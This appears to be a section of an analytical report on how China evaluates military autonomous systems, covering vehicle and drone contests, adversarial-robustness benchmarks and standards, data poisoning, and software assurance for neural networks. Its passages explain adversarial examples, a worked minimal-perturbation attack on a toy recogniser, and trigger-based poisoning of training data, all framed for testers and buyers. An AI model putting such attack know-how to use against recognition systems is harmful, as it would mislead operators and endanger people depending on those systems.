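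The PLA Military Transportation University and the defence contractor Sunward were among the five group winners. Army Recognition's account doesn't give their scores, the number of attempts or how much operators could help. Operator help matters most for the small tracked robots, which Popular Science describes as designed for jobs like bomb disposal. Soldiers usually drive such robots by remote control, so a win in that group could reflect a skilled operator and a sturdy chassis rather than autonomy.

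The 2018 edition, at a training ground in Beijing's Changping District, drew 136 teams from 61 organisations, 26 of them private companies, according to *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* (2018). By 2023 the contest had reached its fifth edition. *China's PLA Challenges and Competitions*, by Chloe Moffett of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collects PLA notices from 2023 and 2024. The notice for the fifth edition lists a "comprehensive scenario" competition, one for innovative concepts and one for algorithms. Presumably only the first needed a working vehicle, so an award from 2023 may be for an idea or software.

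### The civil forerunner

The Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge is older, and its participants have published more about how it works. The National Natural Science Foundation of China launched it in 2009, according to China Daily's *XJTU's unmanned intelligent vehicle wins championship* (2023). The first edition only required vehicles to drive from start to finish without a collision, avoid obstacles on a straight course and respond to a traffic light.

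Later editions tested vehicles in conditions closer to real traffic. In 2018, 21 teams competed on an elevated expressway and on urban and rural roads in Changshu, Jiangsu province, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU ranks first in "Future Challenge"* (2019). In 2020, vehicles had to simulate picking up passengers and taking them to set destinations in city traffic, according to the university's *XJTU's "Pioneer" unmanned vehicle wins championship in the 12th Future Challenge* (2020). The 14th edition, in November 2024, attracted 76 teams. Xi'an Jiaotong's car won the real-traffic event, the university's fifth championship in a row, according to its *XJTU's unmanned intelligent vehicle wins fifth consecutive championship* (2024).

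### One car from start to score

A less successful entrant gives a better view of the contest. Zhao Junqiao, Ye and colleagues (2018), in *TiEV*, describe an electric car that their team at Tongji University converted and entered in 2016 and 2017. An event went roughly like this:

1. **Mapping.** The team built its own road map in advance. It had little choice, because the organisers released the exact task points only 30 minutes before the start. The team's software could map a 12-kilometre route in half an hour.
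2. **Route.** Software found the shortest path through the lane map.
3. **Driving.** The car drove about 12 kilometres of express road with more than 10 tasks, and about 3 kilometres of urban road with more than 20. The tasks in 2017 included avoiding pedestrians, sharing the road with bicycles, passing a mock toll station and driving without satellite navigation. The car recalculated its trajectory every 20 to 80 milliseconds. At 60 km/h, the highest speed limit, it could travel 1.3 metres between one plan and the next.
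4. **Scoring.** Judges combined the tasks completed, the traffic violations and the time taken.

The car came 11th of 25 in 2016 and 13th of 28 in 2017. Its developers' account of what went wrong is more useful to a tester than either ranking. The car could recognise traffic signals, vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, but treated everything else as a generic obstacle. It treated a row of cones or a reflective triangle as something to steer around, when a human driver would understand that the road ahead was blocked. It also had trouble when its map was out of date or the planned path was several metres off. The planner kept searching for the best trajectory, so the car could turn the wheel abruptly when the trajectory changed. The team fixed this by holding the nearest stretch of the trajectory constant.

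A combined score hides differences that would matter to a buyer. Suppose judges gave 5 points for each of 20 tasks and deducted 10 for a traffic violation (these numbers are invented). A car that finished every task but ran a red light would score 90, the same as a car that stopped safely and gave up on two tasks.

The paper also shows why outside observation is useful. Zhao Junqiao and colleagues write in their introduction that the safety design guarantees the car will not collide even if the planner makes a wrong decision. Later they write that it "seldom" collided in experiments, but they give no count. Judges who record every contact could provide one, though only for the contest itself.

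### Contests for swarms and air combat

The air force's swarm challenge, 无人争锋, is probably the event CSET lists as "Uncrewed Supremacy". Its stated aims are to advance swarm technology, explore new operational concepts and move inventions from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. CSET's entry doesn't give a sponsor, site, entrants, rules or results, so it doesn't show how the air force judged the swarms. The review by Zhao, Yu and colleagues lists Chinese swarm trials but doesn't name any contest.

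CSET gives much more detail on "Game of Huashan-2023", a contest in which small swarms fight other drones. The live event had four tasks: precision strike, intercepting drones along a route, cooperative encirclement and a face-to-face duel, which was only a demonstration. The competing algorithms had to coordinate attacks using only real-time data on the targets' positions. This is a fair way to compare coordination, but if the organisers supplied those positions, a swarm could win without being able to find or recognise targets. The notice for another counter-swarm contest that year, "Yuanrong Qihang-2023A", describes existing counter-swarm systems as low in autonomy, poor at handling many targets and slow to respond, which explains the PLA's interest.

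A swarm event at the 2023 World Robot Contest shows how organisers can combine simulation with real machines, although nothing in its rules identifies it as military. Teams first attempted seven simulated tasks, such as changing formation to cross a bridge, and the organisers would choose eight good teams from those that had completed at least four. In the next round, each side's algorithms would control five ground vehicles and ten drones in a mock urban area of 5 by 2 kilometres, according to World Robot Conference's *2023 世界机器人大赛—共融机器人挑战赛群体智能赛项任务简介* (2023). The battle would take place in the virtual system while standardised real machines reproduced it. Standard hardware helps because a team can't win by buying better drones. But machines that re-enact a virtual battle mainly show that they can follow the paths, since their cameras don't have to find an enemy through smoke.

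The air force has also compared software directly in its first "Tianxing Cup", which drew 306 teams for one-on-one air combat between algorithms at medium and short range. Head-to-head results are harder to interpret than times round a course. If program A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A by exploiting a weakness in A's tactics, the champion depends partly on the draw. Even a program that beats all the others has only faced opponents written for the same contest, and a human pilot may fight quite differently.

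### What the judges counted

| Contest | What counted | Who controlled the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Future Challenge, 2017 | Tasks completed, traffic violations, time | Software |
| Future Challenge, 2020 | Efficiency of independent, continuous and safe service | Software |
| "Game of Huashan", 2023 | Strikes on fixed and moving targets, adaptation, defence of a site | Software |
| World Robot Contest swarm event, 2023 | Simulated tasks completed, then a battle between two sides | Software |
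| Student contest, 2025 | Hit rate and time in three of the five events | People |

The student contest's guiding bodies include an office of the Central Military Commission's mobilisation department. Under the rules from 中国航空学会 (2025), the Chinese aeronautics society, competitors steer the drones and unmanned vehicles themselves, so a high hit rate largely reflects the student's skill rather than the machine's autonomy.

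Human interventions are the most direct measure of autonomy, but Zhao Junqiao and colleagues don't include them in their list of what counted in the Changshu competition. They report that their car passed most tasks without human intervention, which leaves open whether it failed the others or needed human help with them. The difference matters because a vehicle that gets stuck may need better planning software, while one that a safety driver has to stop may be dangerous.

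DARPA's contests had some of the same problems. *Research on an Intelligent Behavior Evaluation System for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* recounts that the first Grand Challenge banned remote control and that no vehicle finished. The 2007 Urban Challenge ranked vehicles by time, with penalties for fouls and dangerous behaviour. Some teams got through dense traffic by stopping until a clear gap appeared, avoiding the difficult manoeuvres the contest was supposed to encourage.

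Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology criticised Chinese contests for rewarding caution in the same way, and *A cost function-oriented quantitative evaluation method* rescored the 2010 Future Challenge on the time and quality of each task. The institute's staff also entered the army's 2016 contest, so people in that contest probably knew about the problem.

Driving quality is hard to measure. *Research on an Intelligent Behavior Evaluation System for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* tried to do so with one team's data from the 2017 Future Challenge. The researchers recorded a driver with ten years' experience steering round an obstacle and used the recording to plan an ideal path, which moves 3 metres sideways over 45 metres. They then calculated the Lyapunov exponent of the vehicle's deviations from this path. The exponent, a measure from chaos theory, shows how quickly small differences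 grow. It came to 11.9, and because a positive value indicates chaos, the researchers called the manoeuvre chaotic. But at the planned speed of 9 metres per second the manoeuvre takes about five seconds, which is a very short record for this kind of estimate, and errors in the position data could also make the value positive. The largest distance from the ideal path would have been a cruder measure but much easier to interpret.

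DARPA is now more open about human involvement. Its *Change Log Systems Competition Rules* (2026) publicly lists each revision to the rules of a current robotics contest. One revision clarifies which interactions with the system are prohibited, and another warns that misusing radios will disqualify a team. Teams may have at most five people, split between the control post and the launch zone. Rules like these let outsiders estimate how much of a good score comes from the machine.

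### What a ranking can show

Contests are good at exposing failures that developers didn't expect, particularly physical ones. In *DARPA机器人地下挑战赛*, Leslie describes a four-legged robot in DARPA's underground contest that lost its balance while turning on a rocky slope, rolled down and took almost 40 seconds to get up. A simulator with slightly wrong friction might never produce that fall. Giving teams the same tasks also allows comparisons that separate company trials don't. The army moved its contest from Tahe to Beijing in 2016, so the finalists were tested on at least two kinds of ground.

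Rankings are much weaker evidence of reliability. If two vehicles each attempt 20 independent tasks, and one fails 5% of the time and the other 10%, the worse vehicle will match or beat the better one in about 39% of contests. Five championships in a row are harder to explain by luck, and Xi'an Jiaotong's car was very likely better than its rivals. But some of its advantage may have come from familiarity with the contest, since several editions took place in Changshu and teams could map the roads beforehand.

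Entrants also know what kinds of task to expect, even if they learn the exact locations late. A team that expects a toll station will train for one, just as a manufacturer would train for a published list of scenarios, so its competition result applies best to places that resemble the course.

Nearly every field competition has a winner, but first place only shows that a vehicle did better than the others that day. A purchaser needs to know whether it is good enough for a stated use. The PLA decides whether to approve equipment by comparing it with its development requirements, and a ranking contains no such threshold. If every entrant in a reconnaissance event missed half the targets, the fastest might still win.

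### From a contest to a contract

The army's 2016 contest aimed to explore robotic technologies that might suit the PLA, according to Shephard Media's *China explores military UGV designs*. Some later contests also offered a possible route to development or procurement. According to CSET's summary of the preliminary notice for a 2025 contest on cooperation between air, surface and underwater platforms, a project group would develop the best technologies during the 15th Five-Year Plan period (2026–2030), and the best equipment would get priority through a fast-track arrangement. Winners of a separate live-flight evaluation of very cheap drones "may enter procurement lists".

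These are promises of access, and CSET doesn't trace any winner to a signed contract or a formal PLA test. Its dataset covers only a small fraction of the procurement documents from those years, so such contracts may well exist. The one purchase among its 14 notices was for the contests themselves, an artificial intelligence challenge platform that the buyer sought through negotiation, with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the first-choice supplier.

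Sunward may be an example of a winner that continued with military work. Two years after its win, it showed a new eight-wheeled unmanned troop and cargo carrier at AirShow China, Army Recognition reported. The company clearly still wanted military customers, but an air-show display is advertising and doesn't establish that the PLA tested or bought the vehicle.

It is also unclear from CSET's summary whether the organisers intended the fast track to bring a promising drone to the performance test sooner or to replace part of that test. An earlier test would be harmless, but if the fast track replaced part of it, the approval decision would rest partly on a few runs on a course the team had prepared for.

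## Testing resistance to deception and interference

A competition course may be hard to drive, but its cones and toll stations aren't designed to fool a particular vehicle's software, as an enemy would try to do. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps working when someone deliberately alters its inputs to mislead it. A person may not notice any difference between these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, and the originals. Chinese universities have published large benchmarks of adversarial robustness, and two voluntary CICC standards from 2025 include methods for testing it.

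### What a robustness test does

CICC's *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems* (T/CICC 35018-2025) sets out a three-step test. Testers first state what the adversary may change and what the adversary knows about the model. They then use established methods to generate altered inputs within those limits. Finally, they compare the model's accuracy and confidence on the altered inputs with those on clean inputs.

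A network's measured robustness depends on how much the attacker is assumed to know about it. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, tested an ordinary network on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. It correctly classified 82.3% of clean pictures, 70.6% of pictures altered to fool a different network, and 0.0% of pictures altered by the same type of attack to fool the network itself. A manufacturer could truthfully quote the 70.6%, but an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may have the network itself, so the 0.0% is the safer figure for a military buyer.

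CICC's reliability standard, T/CICC 35012-2025, defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under a stated alteration. It also defines the average robust accuracy over several alterations and the drop from accuracy on unaltered inputs to that average. Its "pass-all" rate is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every alteration.

The pass-all rate can be much lower than the average. Suppose a recogniser identifies 100 clean pictures correctly, and 80 of them correctly under each of three alterations. Its average robust accuracy is 80%. If the same 20 pictures fail each time, the pass-all rate is also 80%, but if a different 20 fail each time, it is only 40%. In the second case, an enemy who can pick the best alteration for each picture can cut the recogniser's accuracy to 40%. Yet the standard's advice on training models to resist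 attacks makes the average the final acceptance measure, which is too lenient for military use.

### The smallest change that fools a model

T/CICC 35018-2025 also measures how large a change the adversary needs:

ρ(*f*, *x*) = min ‖*r*‖ such that *f*(*x* + *r*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *f* is the model, *x* the original input and *r* the change. ‖*r*‖ is the size of the change, for example the largest change to any one pixel. A higher ρ means the model is harder to fool.

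A toy recogniser shows why ρ is hard to measure. It takes three brightness readings, *a*, *b* and *c*, calculates 2*a* − *b* + *c* minus a fixed number, and reports a vehicle if the result is above zero. For one picture the result is 0.20. If testers darken all three readings equally, the answer changes at 0.10. But an adversary who darkens *a* and *c* and brightens *b* by the same amount lowers the result by four times that amount, so a change of 0.05 is enough. The testers have therefore overestimated the recogniser's robustness by a factor of two.

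For this recogniser, simple arithmetic proves that no change below 0.05 can alter the answer. Real networks need formal verification, in which software calculates a range that contains every possible output for inputs within the limit. The range usually includes outputs that can't occur, so the software might prove safety only up to 0.03. The true value then lies between the largest change the software has proved harmless and the smallest that testers have found harmful.

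T/CICC 35018-2025 describes attack tests as assessing the lower limit of robustness. This is misleading because a better attack may succeed where the tested one failed. *RobustBench* (2020), an international benchmark, warns that researchers often overestimate robustness for this reason. It uses a standard set of attacks that had exposed more weaknesses than almost all of the researchers' original evaluations.

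A proof covers only the changes that the testers specified, so a proof about slight changes in brightness doesn't apply to mud on the lens. The formula also compares the model's new answer with its old one, not with the correct one. A recogniser that answers "no vehicle" to every picture would never change its answer, even though it would be useless, so ρ means little without the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

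### The Chinese benchmarks

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), from Tsinghua University and the company RealAI, compared attacks and defences using robustness curves. One kind of curve plots accuracy against the strength of the alteration to the input, which prevents a researcher from picking the one strength at which a favoured model does best. The RealSafe benchmark covered 15 attacks and 16 defences, according to *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021).

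The Tsinghua group and RealAI later worked with Alibaba and others on ARES-Bench. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) used it to test 55 ImageNet models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They compared convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring areas, with Transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. Earlier studies had disagreed on which kind resists attacks better, and the group traced the disagreement to differences in how much alteration each study allowed.

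The best model was a Transformer that its developers had trained on altered pictures with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training. It classified more than 60% of pictures correctly when an adversary could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. This was a new best result, but changes most people would hardly see could still cause errors on more than a third of the pictures.

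Liu Xianglong's group at Beihang University helped to produce two benchmarks. Guo and colleagues' framework has 23 measures, including how much of a network's internal range the test inputs exercise. They tried it on ImageNet and on two sets of smaller pictures, one of everyday objects and one of house numbers. On the small pictures of objects, the strongest standard attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 89.4% to 0.0%, while the best of the defended networks kept 50.3%. On ImageNet, no defended network kept more than 1.5% accuracy against the same attack. The 60% reported in ARES-Bench two years later suggests considerable progress, though the attacks may have differed in strength.

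*RobustART* covers 49 standard network designs and more than 1,200 generated by software. Tang and colleagues trained the standard designs in the same way, so that differences in the results would come from the designs. Transformers were more robust to deliberate attacks, and convolutional networks were more robust to natural disturbances. Some lightweight designs did not improve with a larger network or more training data, which matters for a small drone whose computer can run only lightweight networks. *RobustART* also tests "system noise", such as a change in the software that decodes or resizes an image. A new camera decoder could therefore justify a new robustness test even if the network is unchanged.

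Liu Chang and colleagues objected that giving every design the same training produces weaker models than the best available. That is a fair objection for a buyer to raise, but identical training makes it easier to see what each design contributes.

*CANARY*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues, describes another platform, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, for testing image classifiers. More recently, in May 2026, the Beijing research institute Zhiyuan, Beihang and other institutions released FlagSafe, a platform for attacking, defending and inspecting large models, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026).

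### How close these groups are to the military

The public links between the benchmarks and the PLA are weak. Beihang's introduction to its AISafety platform lists defence among the fields that already use AI, but only as background to the project, not as a customer. The platform's stated purpose is to support an open-source AI community, with demonstrations in image classification, text and speech. The Beihang group says that the industry ministry's algorithm-testing platform has adopted AISafety and that the group has used it to evaluate systems from 15 leading AI companies, both of which are civil uses.

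Guo's co-authors include people from Beihang's Institute of Unmanned System and the National Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation. These affiliations suggest an interest in unmanned systems, but their experiments used ordinary photographs. *RobustART* has co-authors from the company SenseTime and from Berkeley, Johns Hopkins and Oxford.

RealAI was set up in 2018 with support from Tsinghua's AI institute, and a Beijing government-backed fund later invested in it (Notrice, *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing*, 2024). Its chief executive said in 2024 that it had served more than 100 clients in government, finance and other sectors (TMTPost, *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*). "Government" could include the military, but nothing in the statement confirms this. RealAI also helped Baidu, Tencent and the China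 Academy of Information and Communications Technology write the academy's AI security framework, *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (2020), under the guidance of the civil industry ministry.

The CICC standards have a more direct link to the defence industry. The ordnance software centre and one of the shipbuilding institutes that helped to write the reliability standard also helped to write T/CICC 35018-2025. Beihang is a drafter too, but Liu Xianglong is not named as one, so the university's involvement doesn't show a link between his platform and the standard.

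A contract would be better evidence than any of these affiliations. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. An award to one of these groups for robustness testing would show that the PLA was a customer, but not that it had used a robustness score to approve a weapon.

### Camouflage, jamming and false signals

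An enemy can usually attack an autonomous system without editing a digital image. *Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned System Cooperation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), published in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, examines threats to whole teams of unmanned vehicles and presents the security of such teams as a way to strengthen China's armed forces. These threats include interference with drones' navigation and enemies who cut, read or alter the messages between vehicles or take control of the vehicles. The paper also warns that a team that keeps learning might develop in the wrong direction.

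They recommended encryption, two-way identity checks, and networks that can reorganise after a failure. They also wanted developers to add many adversarial examples to the training of decision software, to serve as imaginary enemies. These precautions are sensible, but they don't stop every attack. If false satellite signals make a drone place itself a kilometre too far east, it will send its neighbours the wrong position in a properly encrypted message. The message will pass the identity check, which verifies only the sender.

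| Threat | What reaches the system | What testers could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage or a printed pattern | A real target that looks like something else | Missed targets at each distance, angle and light level |
| Decoy | A false target that looks real | False alarms and wasted attacks |
| Jamming | Weak, late or missing data | Performance at each jamming strength, and recovery time |
| False navigation signals | A believable but wrong position | Position error, and time until the system notices |
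| Corrupted training data | An input that triggers a planted error | Share of planted samples that the developer's checks find |

Shi and colleagues proposed a national platform for verifying unmanned systems, but their paper is a strategy study and reports no tests. CICC's 2025 standards have since specified some test methods. For deceptive printed patterns, T/CICC 35012-2025 recommends reporting how often the deception works across angles, lighting and distances, and repeating the test on site. Tests of false sensor signals should take place in simulation or on a closed range, and should record false detections, missed detections and position errors. For noise, bad weather and poor communications, testers should increase the disturbance in steps and record how performance falls and recovers.

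Testers need to distinguish between jamming and false navigation signals. A drone can detect the loss of its satellite signal and switch to other sensors, but it may follow a false signal in the wrong direction without detecting the error. Passing the test of lost satellite navigation in CICC's swarm standard is therefore little evidence that a swarm can detect a false signal.

Decoys need a different test from altered pictures. A network that labels an inflatable tank "tank" has recognised the shape correctly, and it may do so just as reliably after small changes to the picture. High robust accuracy could even make the system attack decoys more consistently. Testers have to put real and false targets on the same range and count how many of each the system attacks. A second sensor, such as an infrared camera, helps if it fails for different reasons from the first, but a heated decoy may fool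 both.

### Corrupted training data

Data poisoning happens before a system reaches the test range. An attacker adds altered samples to the training data so that the finished network makes a chosen mistake when a particular trigger appears. For example, it might recognise lorries normally but miss any lorry with a certain mark on its roof. The network could pass thousands of trials if none of the lorries carried the mark.

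T/CICC 35018-2025 measures how well a developer's defences find such samples:

Detection rate = poisoned samples found ÷ (poisoned samples found + poisoned samples missed)

If testers plant 100 poisoned pictures among 10,000 and the defences find 95, the rate is 95%. The remaining five may still be enough to plant the error, so the testers should also train a network on the filtered data and test it with the trigger. The formula also ignores false alarms, so a filter that rejected all 10,000 pictures would score 100% even though no training data would remain.

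The rate also depends on the kind of poison the testers chose, and an enemy may hide samples in a way they didn't test. For a real dataset, nobody knows how many poisoned samples the defences missed, so the rate can't be calculated. Records of where each picture came from and who labelled it may protect a military buyer better than a high score on planted samples.

### Whether small pixel changes matter in battle

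Researchers arguably focus too much on attacks that alter pixels. An enemy would have to break into a drone's computer to edit its images, whereas rain, smoke and ordinary decoys can affect any drone. Tang and colleagues themselves rate adversarial noise as infrequent and natural noise as frequent. Guo and colleagues found that networks that resisted attacks well could still be vulnerable to corruption such as snow and blur, and advised testing for both.

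Training a recogniser to resist attacks can make it less accurate in natural conditions. Liu Chang and colleagues found that, for a given network design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on most of the datasets with natural shifts, such as unfamiliar backgrounds or viewpoints. In Guo and colleagues' ImageNet tests, one defence reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 82.3% to 74.2%, and accuracy against the strongest attack was still only 0.2%.

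The usual reply is that an enemy can paint a rare pattern on every vehicle without access to the drone's computer. Digital attack tests are also easy enough to repeat after every retraining, while a smoke trial needs a range, vehicles and suitable wind.

This is a good reason to run the tests, but a weaker reason to rely on their scores. A limit of 4 steps in 255 excludes a painted panel, which completely changes a small part of the picture, so a network could do well within the limit and still miss the painted vehicle. Trials with smoke, weather, camouflage and decoys should count for more in an approval decision than digital attacks, which are most useful for finding faults early.

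Testers also need to combine the two kinds of test. T/CICC 35012-2025 suggests combining adversarial examples with changes in brightness, viewing angle and partial cover. A recogniser might find 90% of plain vehicles in smoke and 90% of patterned vehicles in clear air. If the two effects are independent, it will find 81% of patterned vehicles in smoke. But if the smoke hides the features it uses to recognise patterned vehicles, it may find almost none, and separate trials wouldn't reveal this.

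## Fitting learned components into military software and airworthiness standards

Flight tests, simulations and robustness tests measure a finished system. Software and airworthiness standards also require evidence of how developers built it, because even simple programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. Most of this evidence depends on developers having written down what the software should do and then written code to do it, but they don't write a neural network's internal parameters this way.

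### The chain of evidence for ordinary software

Consider an alarm that tells a drone's operator when fuel is low. The evidence for it builds up in six steps:

1. **Requirement.** The developers write that the alarm must sound within one second of fuel falling below 10%.
2. **Design.** They assign this requirement to a fuel-monitoring module and record the link.
3. **Code.** A programmer writes a comparison between the fuel reading and 10%, and colleagues review it.
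4. **Test.** Testers run the code with fuel at 9%, 10% and 11%, while a tool records which lines and branches have run.
5. **Configuration control.** The maker freezes the version that passed, and every later change needs approval.
6. **Approval.** The PLA uses the evidence in its decision on the drone.

A reviewer can follow this chain from requirements to code to find missing functions, and from code back to requirements to find functions nobody asked for, which may be dangerous.

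Several GJB standards each cover part of this work. The current documentation standard took effect on 1 March 2022, as Wang Wei (2024) notes in *Research on the Analysis and Application of GJB 438C—2021*. The Equipment Development Department's *Military software configuration management* (2021) took effect the same day. Older standards remain in use, such as the former General Armament Department's *General requirements for military software quality assurance* (2013). The Equipment Development Department's *Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance* (2023) covers the final step, handover to the customer.

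| Standard | What it governs |
|---|---|
| GJB 2786A-2009 | Software development as a whole |
| GJB 438C-2021 | The documents developers have to write |
| GJB 8114-2013 | Safe programming in C and C++ |
| GJB 439A-2013 | Software quality assurance |
| GJB 5235A-2021 | Software versions and changes |
| GJB 5000B-2021 | The maturity of a developer's processes |
| GJB 900A-2012 | Safety work on equipment in general |
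| GJB/Z 102A-2012 and GJB/Z 142-2004 | Guides to software safety design and analysis |
| GJB 3677B-2023 | Inspection and acceptance of equipment |

Two voluntary standards from 2025, CICC's *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex software systems* and T/CICC 35016-2025, cite most of these editions, so the editions were probably still current then. Unlike the others, GJB 5000B rates organisations, using five levels. A firm with a high rating has orderly processes but could still deliver a poor network.

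### A target recogniser in the same chain

Suppose the drone also carries a neural network that has to detect at least 95% of tracked vehicles by day, at ranges of up to 2 kilometres. Reviewers can't point to the part of the network that meets this requirement. The code only multiplies and adds. The network's detections depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each weight contributes a little to many answers. Dong Lei, Liu and colleagues (2023), of the Civil Aviation University of China, make this point in *Research progress of AI-based avionics system certification for airworthiness compliance* and conclude that such a network doesn't fit the requirement-based checks in DO-178C, the main international standard for civil airborne software.

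A developer can still produce paperwork that looks complete. CICC recommends a traceability matrix that links every safety requirement to at least one design element and one test. The developer could link every recognition requirement to the same file of weights and report 100% coverage, but reviewers would learn nothing from the matrix.

Code coverage is even less informative. The program for a simple network repeats the same few lines for each neuron, multiplying the inputs by the weights, adding them up and replacing a negative total with zero. The only branch depends on whether the total is negative. A single picture will almost certainly produce both negative and non-negative totals, so one test runs every line and every branch. A network with random weights, which recognises nothing, would also get 100% coverage.

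Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage inside the network. DO-178C's strictest criterion requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Dong Lei and colleagues review a 2018 adaptation of this idea by Youcheng Sun and colleagues. In one version, testers look for two pictures between which only one neuron in a layer switches on or off, and a chosen neuron in the next layer switches too. Two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each contain a million such pairs of neurons. Even full coverage would show only that the tests had exercised the network, not that it gave the right answers. Shi, Yin and Shi, of Beihang University, also see limitations in the existing criteria and propose another in *Markov model based coverage testing of deep learning software systems*.

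The training pictures and their labels settle many questions that the written requirement leaves open, such as whether a burnt-out tank, or one under netting with only its gun showing, counts as a tracked vehicle. The people who label the pictures make such decisions thousands of times, and the network learns those decisions. Their labels are in effect a specification, so reviewers should check them as carefully as a written one. If two labellers disagree on 3% of 20,000 pictures, the specification is unclear for 600 of them.

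GJB 5235A-2021 doesn't mention machine learning, but makers could use it to control the data and tools used to train a network. The controlled documents for a piece of software can include data as well as code, so a maker could freeze the training pictures and labels. The training program would also qualify for control, because the criteria cover tools that affect the quality of the delivered software. A network that the maker downloaded and adapted would probably count as "non-developed" software, which the maker has to identify, track and audit. However, nothing in the standard specifically requires a maker to control training data.

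Moving the trained network to the drone's computer can also change its behaviour, because developers often round the weights to save memory and power. Suppose the network reports a vehicle when its score is above 0.5, and a distant tank scores 0.503 in the laboratory. If rounding reduces the score to 0.497, the drone misses the tank even though nobody has made a programming error. Dong Lei and colleagues want developers to identify every such conversion and confirm that it doesn't affect behaviour. For most networks, it is more realistic to measure how many answers change.

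### Retraining as a design change

Under GJB 5235A-2021, a change to military software begins with an application. The maker evaluates how the change would affect technical performance, interfaces, use, schedule and cost, and a control board then approves, rejects or postpones it. An approved change to a frozen version creates a new version. Retraining should go through the same steps, because it changes the design even if the code stays the same. The standard's sample change report has boxes for the engineering environment, program, database, documents and "other". A maker could make a redesign look like a routine update by filing new weights under "database".

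Evaluating the effects of retraining is the hard part. Suppose the old network gets 9,500 of 10,000 test pictures right, and the retrained one gets 9,600. The retrained network may have corrected 300 old mistakes and made 200 new ones. If most of the new mistakes are on pictures taken at dusk, the drone has become worse at one of its tasks. The change report should list the answers that went from right to wrong as well as the two totals.

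The maker must also be able to recreate earlier versions, and must keep the tools, commands and parameters it used. Restoring a saved file of weights is easy, but repeating the training may not produce the same weights, because training usually involves random choices and parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time. A practical test would be to train the network several times and check that every version meets its requirements. If only one in five does, the developers probably don't understand why that one works.

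Chinese military software practice also expects developers to find the cause of a problem before closing it. Yang, Wang and Liu (2024), one of them from a PLA representative office in Qingdao, describe the procedure in *Reason Analysis and Problem Zeroing Practice of GJB 5000B*. For a network that misses lorries at dusk, the nearest equivalent may be an experiment in which developers train one version with extra dusk pictures and another with the same number of extra daytime pictures. If only the dusk pictures fix the problem, that is good evidence that a lack of them caused it, even though the developers can't identify the faulty weights.

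No public GJB standard appears to set requirements for machine learning itself, though an unpublished one may exist. In *Research on the standard system framework of intelligent weaponry*, Xu (2020), of the state defence electronics group CETC, proposed a framework of standards for AI-enabled weapons and recommended work on future standards. A voluntary CICC standard for wargaming software, T/CICC 31007-2025, covers the training and evaluation of models and cites GJB 438C. Two PLA universities helped draft it, but its stated uses are defence education, emergency response and commercial games, so it is weak evidence of how the PLA documents a learned component in a weapon.

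### Airworthiness and levels of criticality

An aircraft is airworthy if it is fit to fly safely. The PLA's configuration qualification and fielding approval are the formal decisions that allow its drones to enter service. A civil certificate doesn't do this, because China's civil aviation law has long excluded aircraft on military, customs and police duty. Little is public about how reviewers judge airworthiness in either decision.

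Military projects also use civil methods. Luo, Yang and Xu (2024), engineers at a company in Chengdu, write in *Comparative Analysis and Research on the Airborne Software Standard* that military airborne software has to satisfy DO-178C as well as GJB 5000B. They don't speak for the PLA, and it's unclear whether the requirement applies to every aircraft.

DO-178C sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more dangerous:

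| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every branch |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No coverage requirement |

These levels measure danger to the flight, so they are a poor guide to the danger from a weapon. A network that guides a landing could be level A, but the same network could be level E if it only marked targets on an operator's screen, because mistaking a bus for a missile launcher wouldn't make the aircraft less safe to fly. GJB 900A, which covers equipment safety in general, would be a more natural standard for addressing the hazard of misidentified targets. An airworthiness approval alone wouldn't show that anyone had examined that hazard.

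### What Chinese aviation researchers propose

Dong Lei and colleagues build on "learning assurance", a process that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed in 2020. Its W-shaped diagram runs down from the requirements to the data and training, up through checks of the trained model, down again to installing the model on the aircraft's computer, and up through checks of the installed version. EASA and the company Daedalean have since published a further report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024).

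This moves much of the burden of proof from the code to the data. Dong Lei and colleagues want checks that the data are, among other things, correct, complete, representative, independent and traceable. Some of these requirements conflict. If snow covers the ground on 1% of missions, a representative set of 10,000 pictures contains only 100 with snow. A network that gets all 100 right could still fail on about 3% of snowy pictures. The developers would need extra snow pictures to get a useful result, and would then have to correct for the extra pictures when estimating overall performance.

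A test set can easily lose its independence from the training set. If a team films 100 flights and shuffles all the frames together before splitting them, almost identical frames will end up in both sets, and memorizing particular tanks will raise the network's test score. Putting each flight entirely in one set avoids this, although it leaves fewer distinct situations in each set.

Dong Lei and colleagues would also restrict a learned function to its operational design domain. For the target recogniser, this might mean daylight and ranges below 2 kilometres. The drone can enforce those limits with a clock and a rangefinder, but no simple sensor can detect that an enemy is using unfamiliar camouflage. Dong and colleagues would add a runtime monitor that switches to a backup if the learned part behaves incorrectly.

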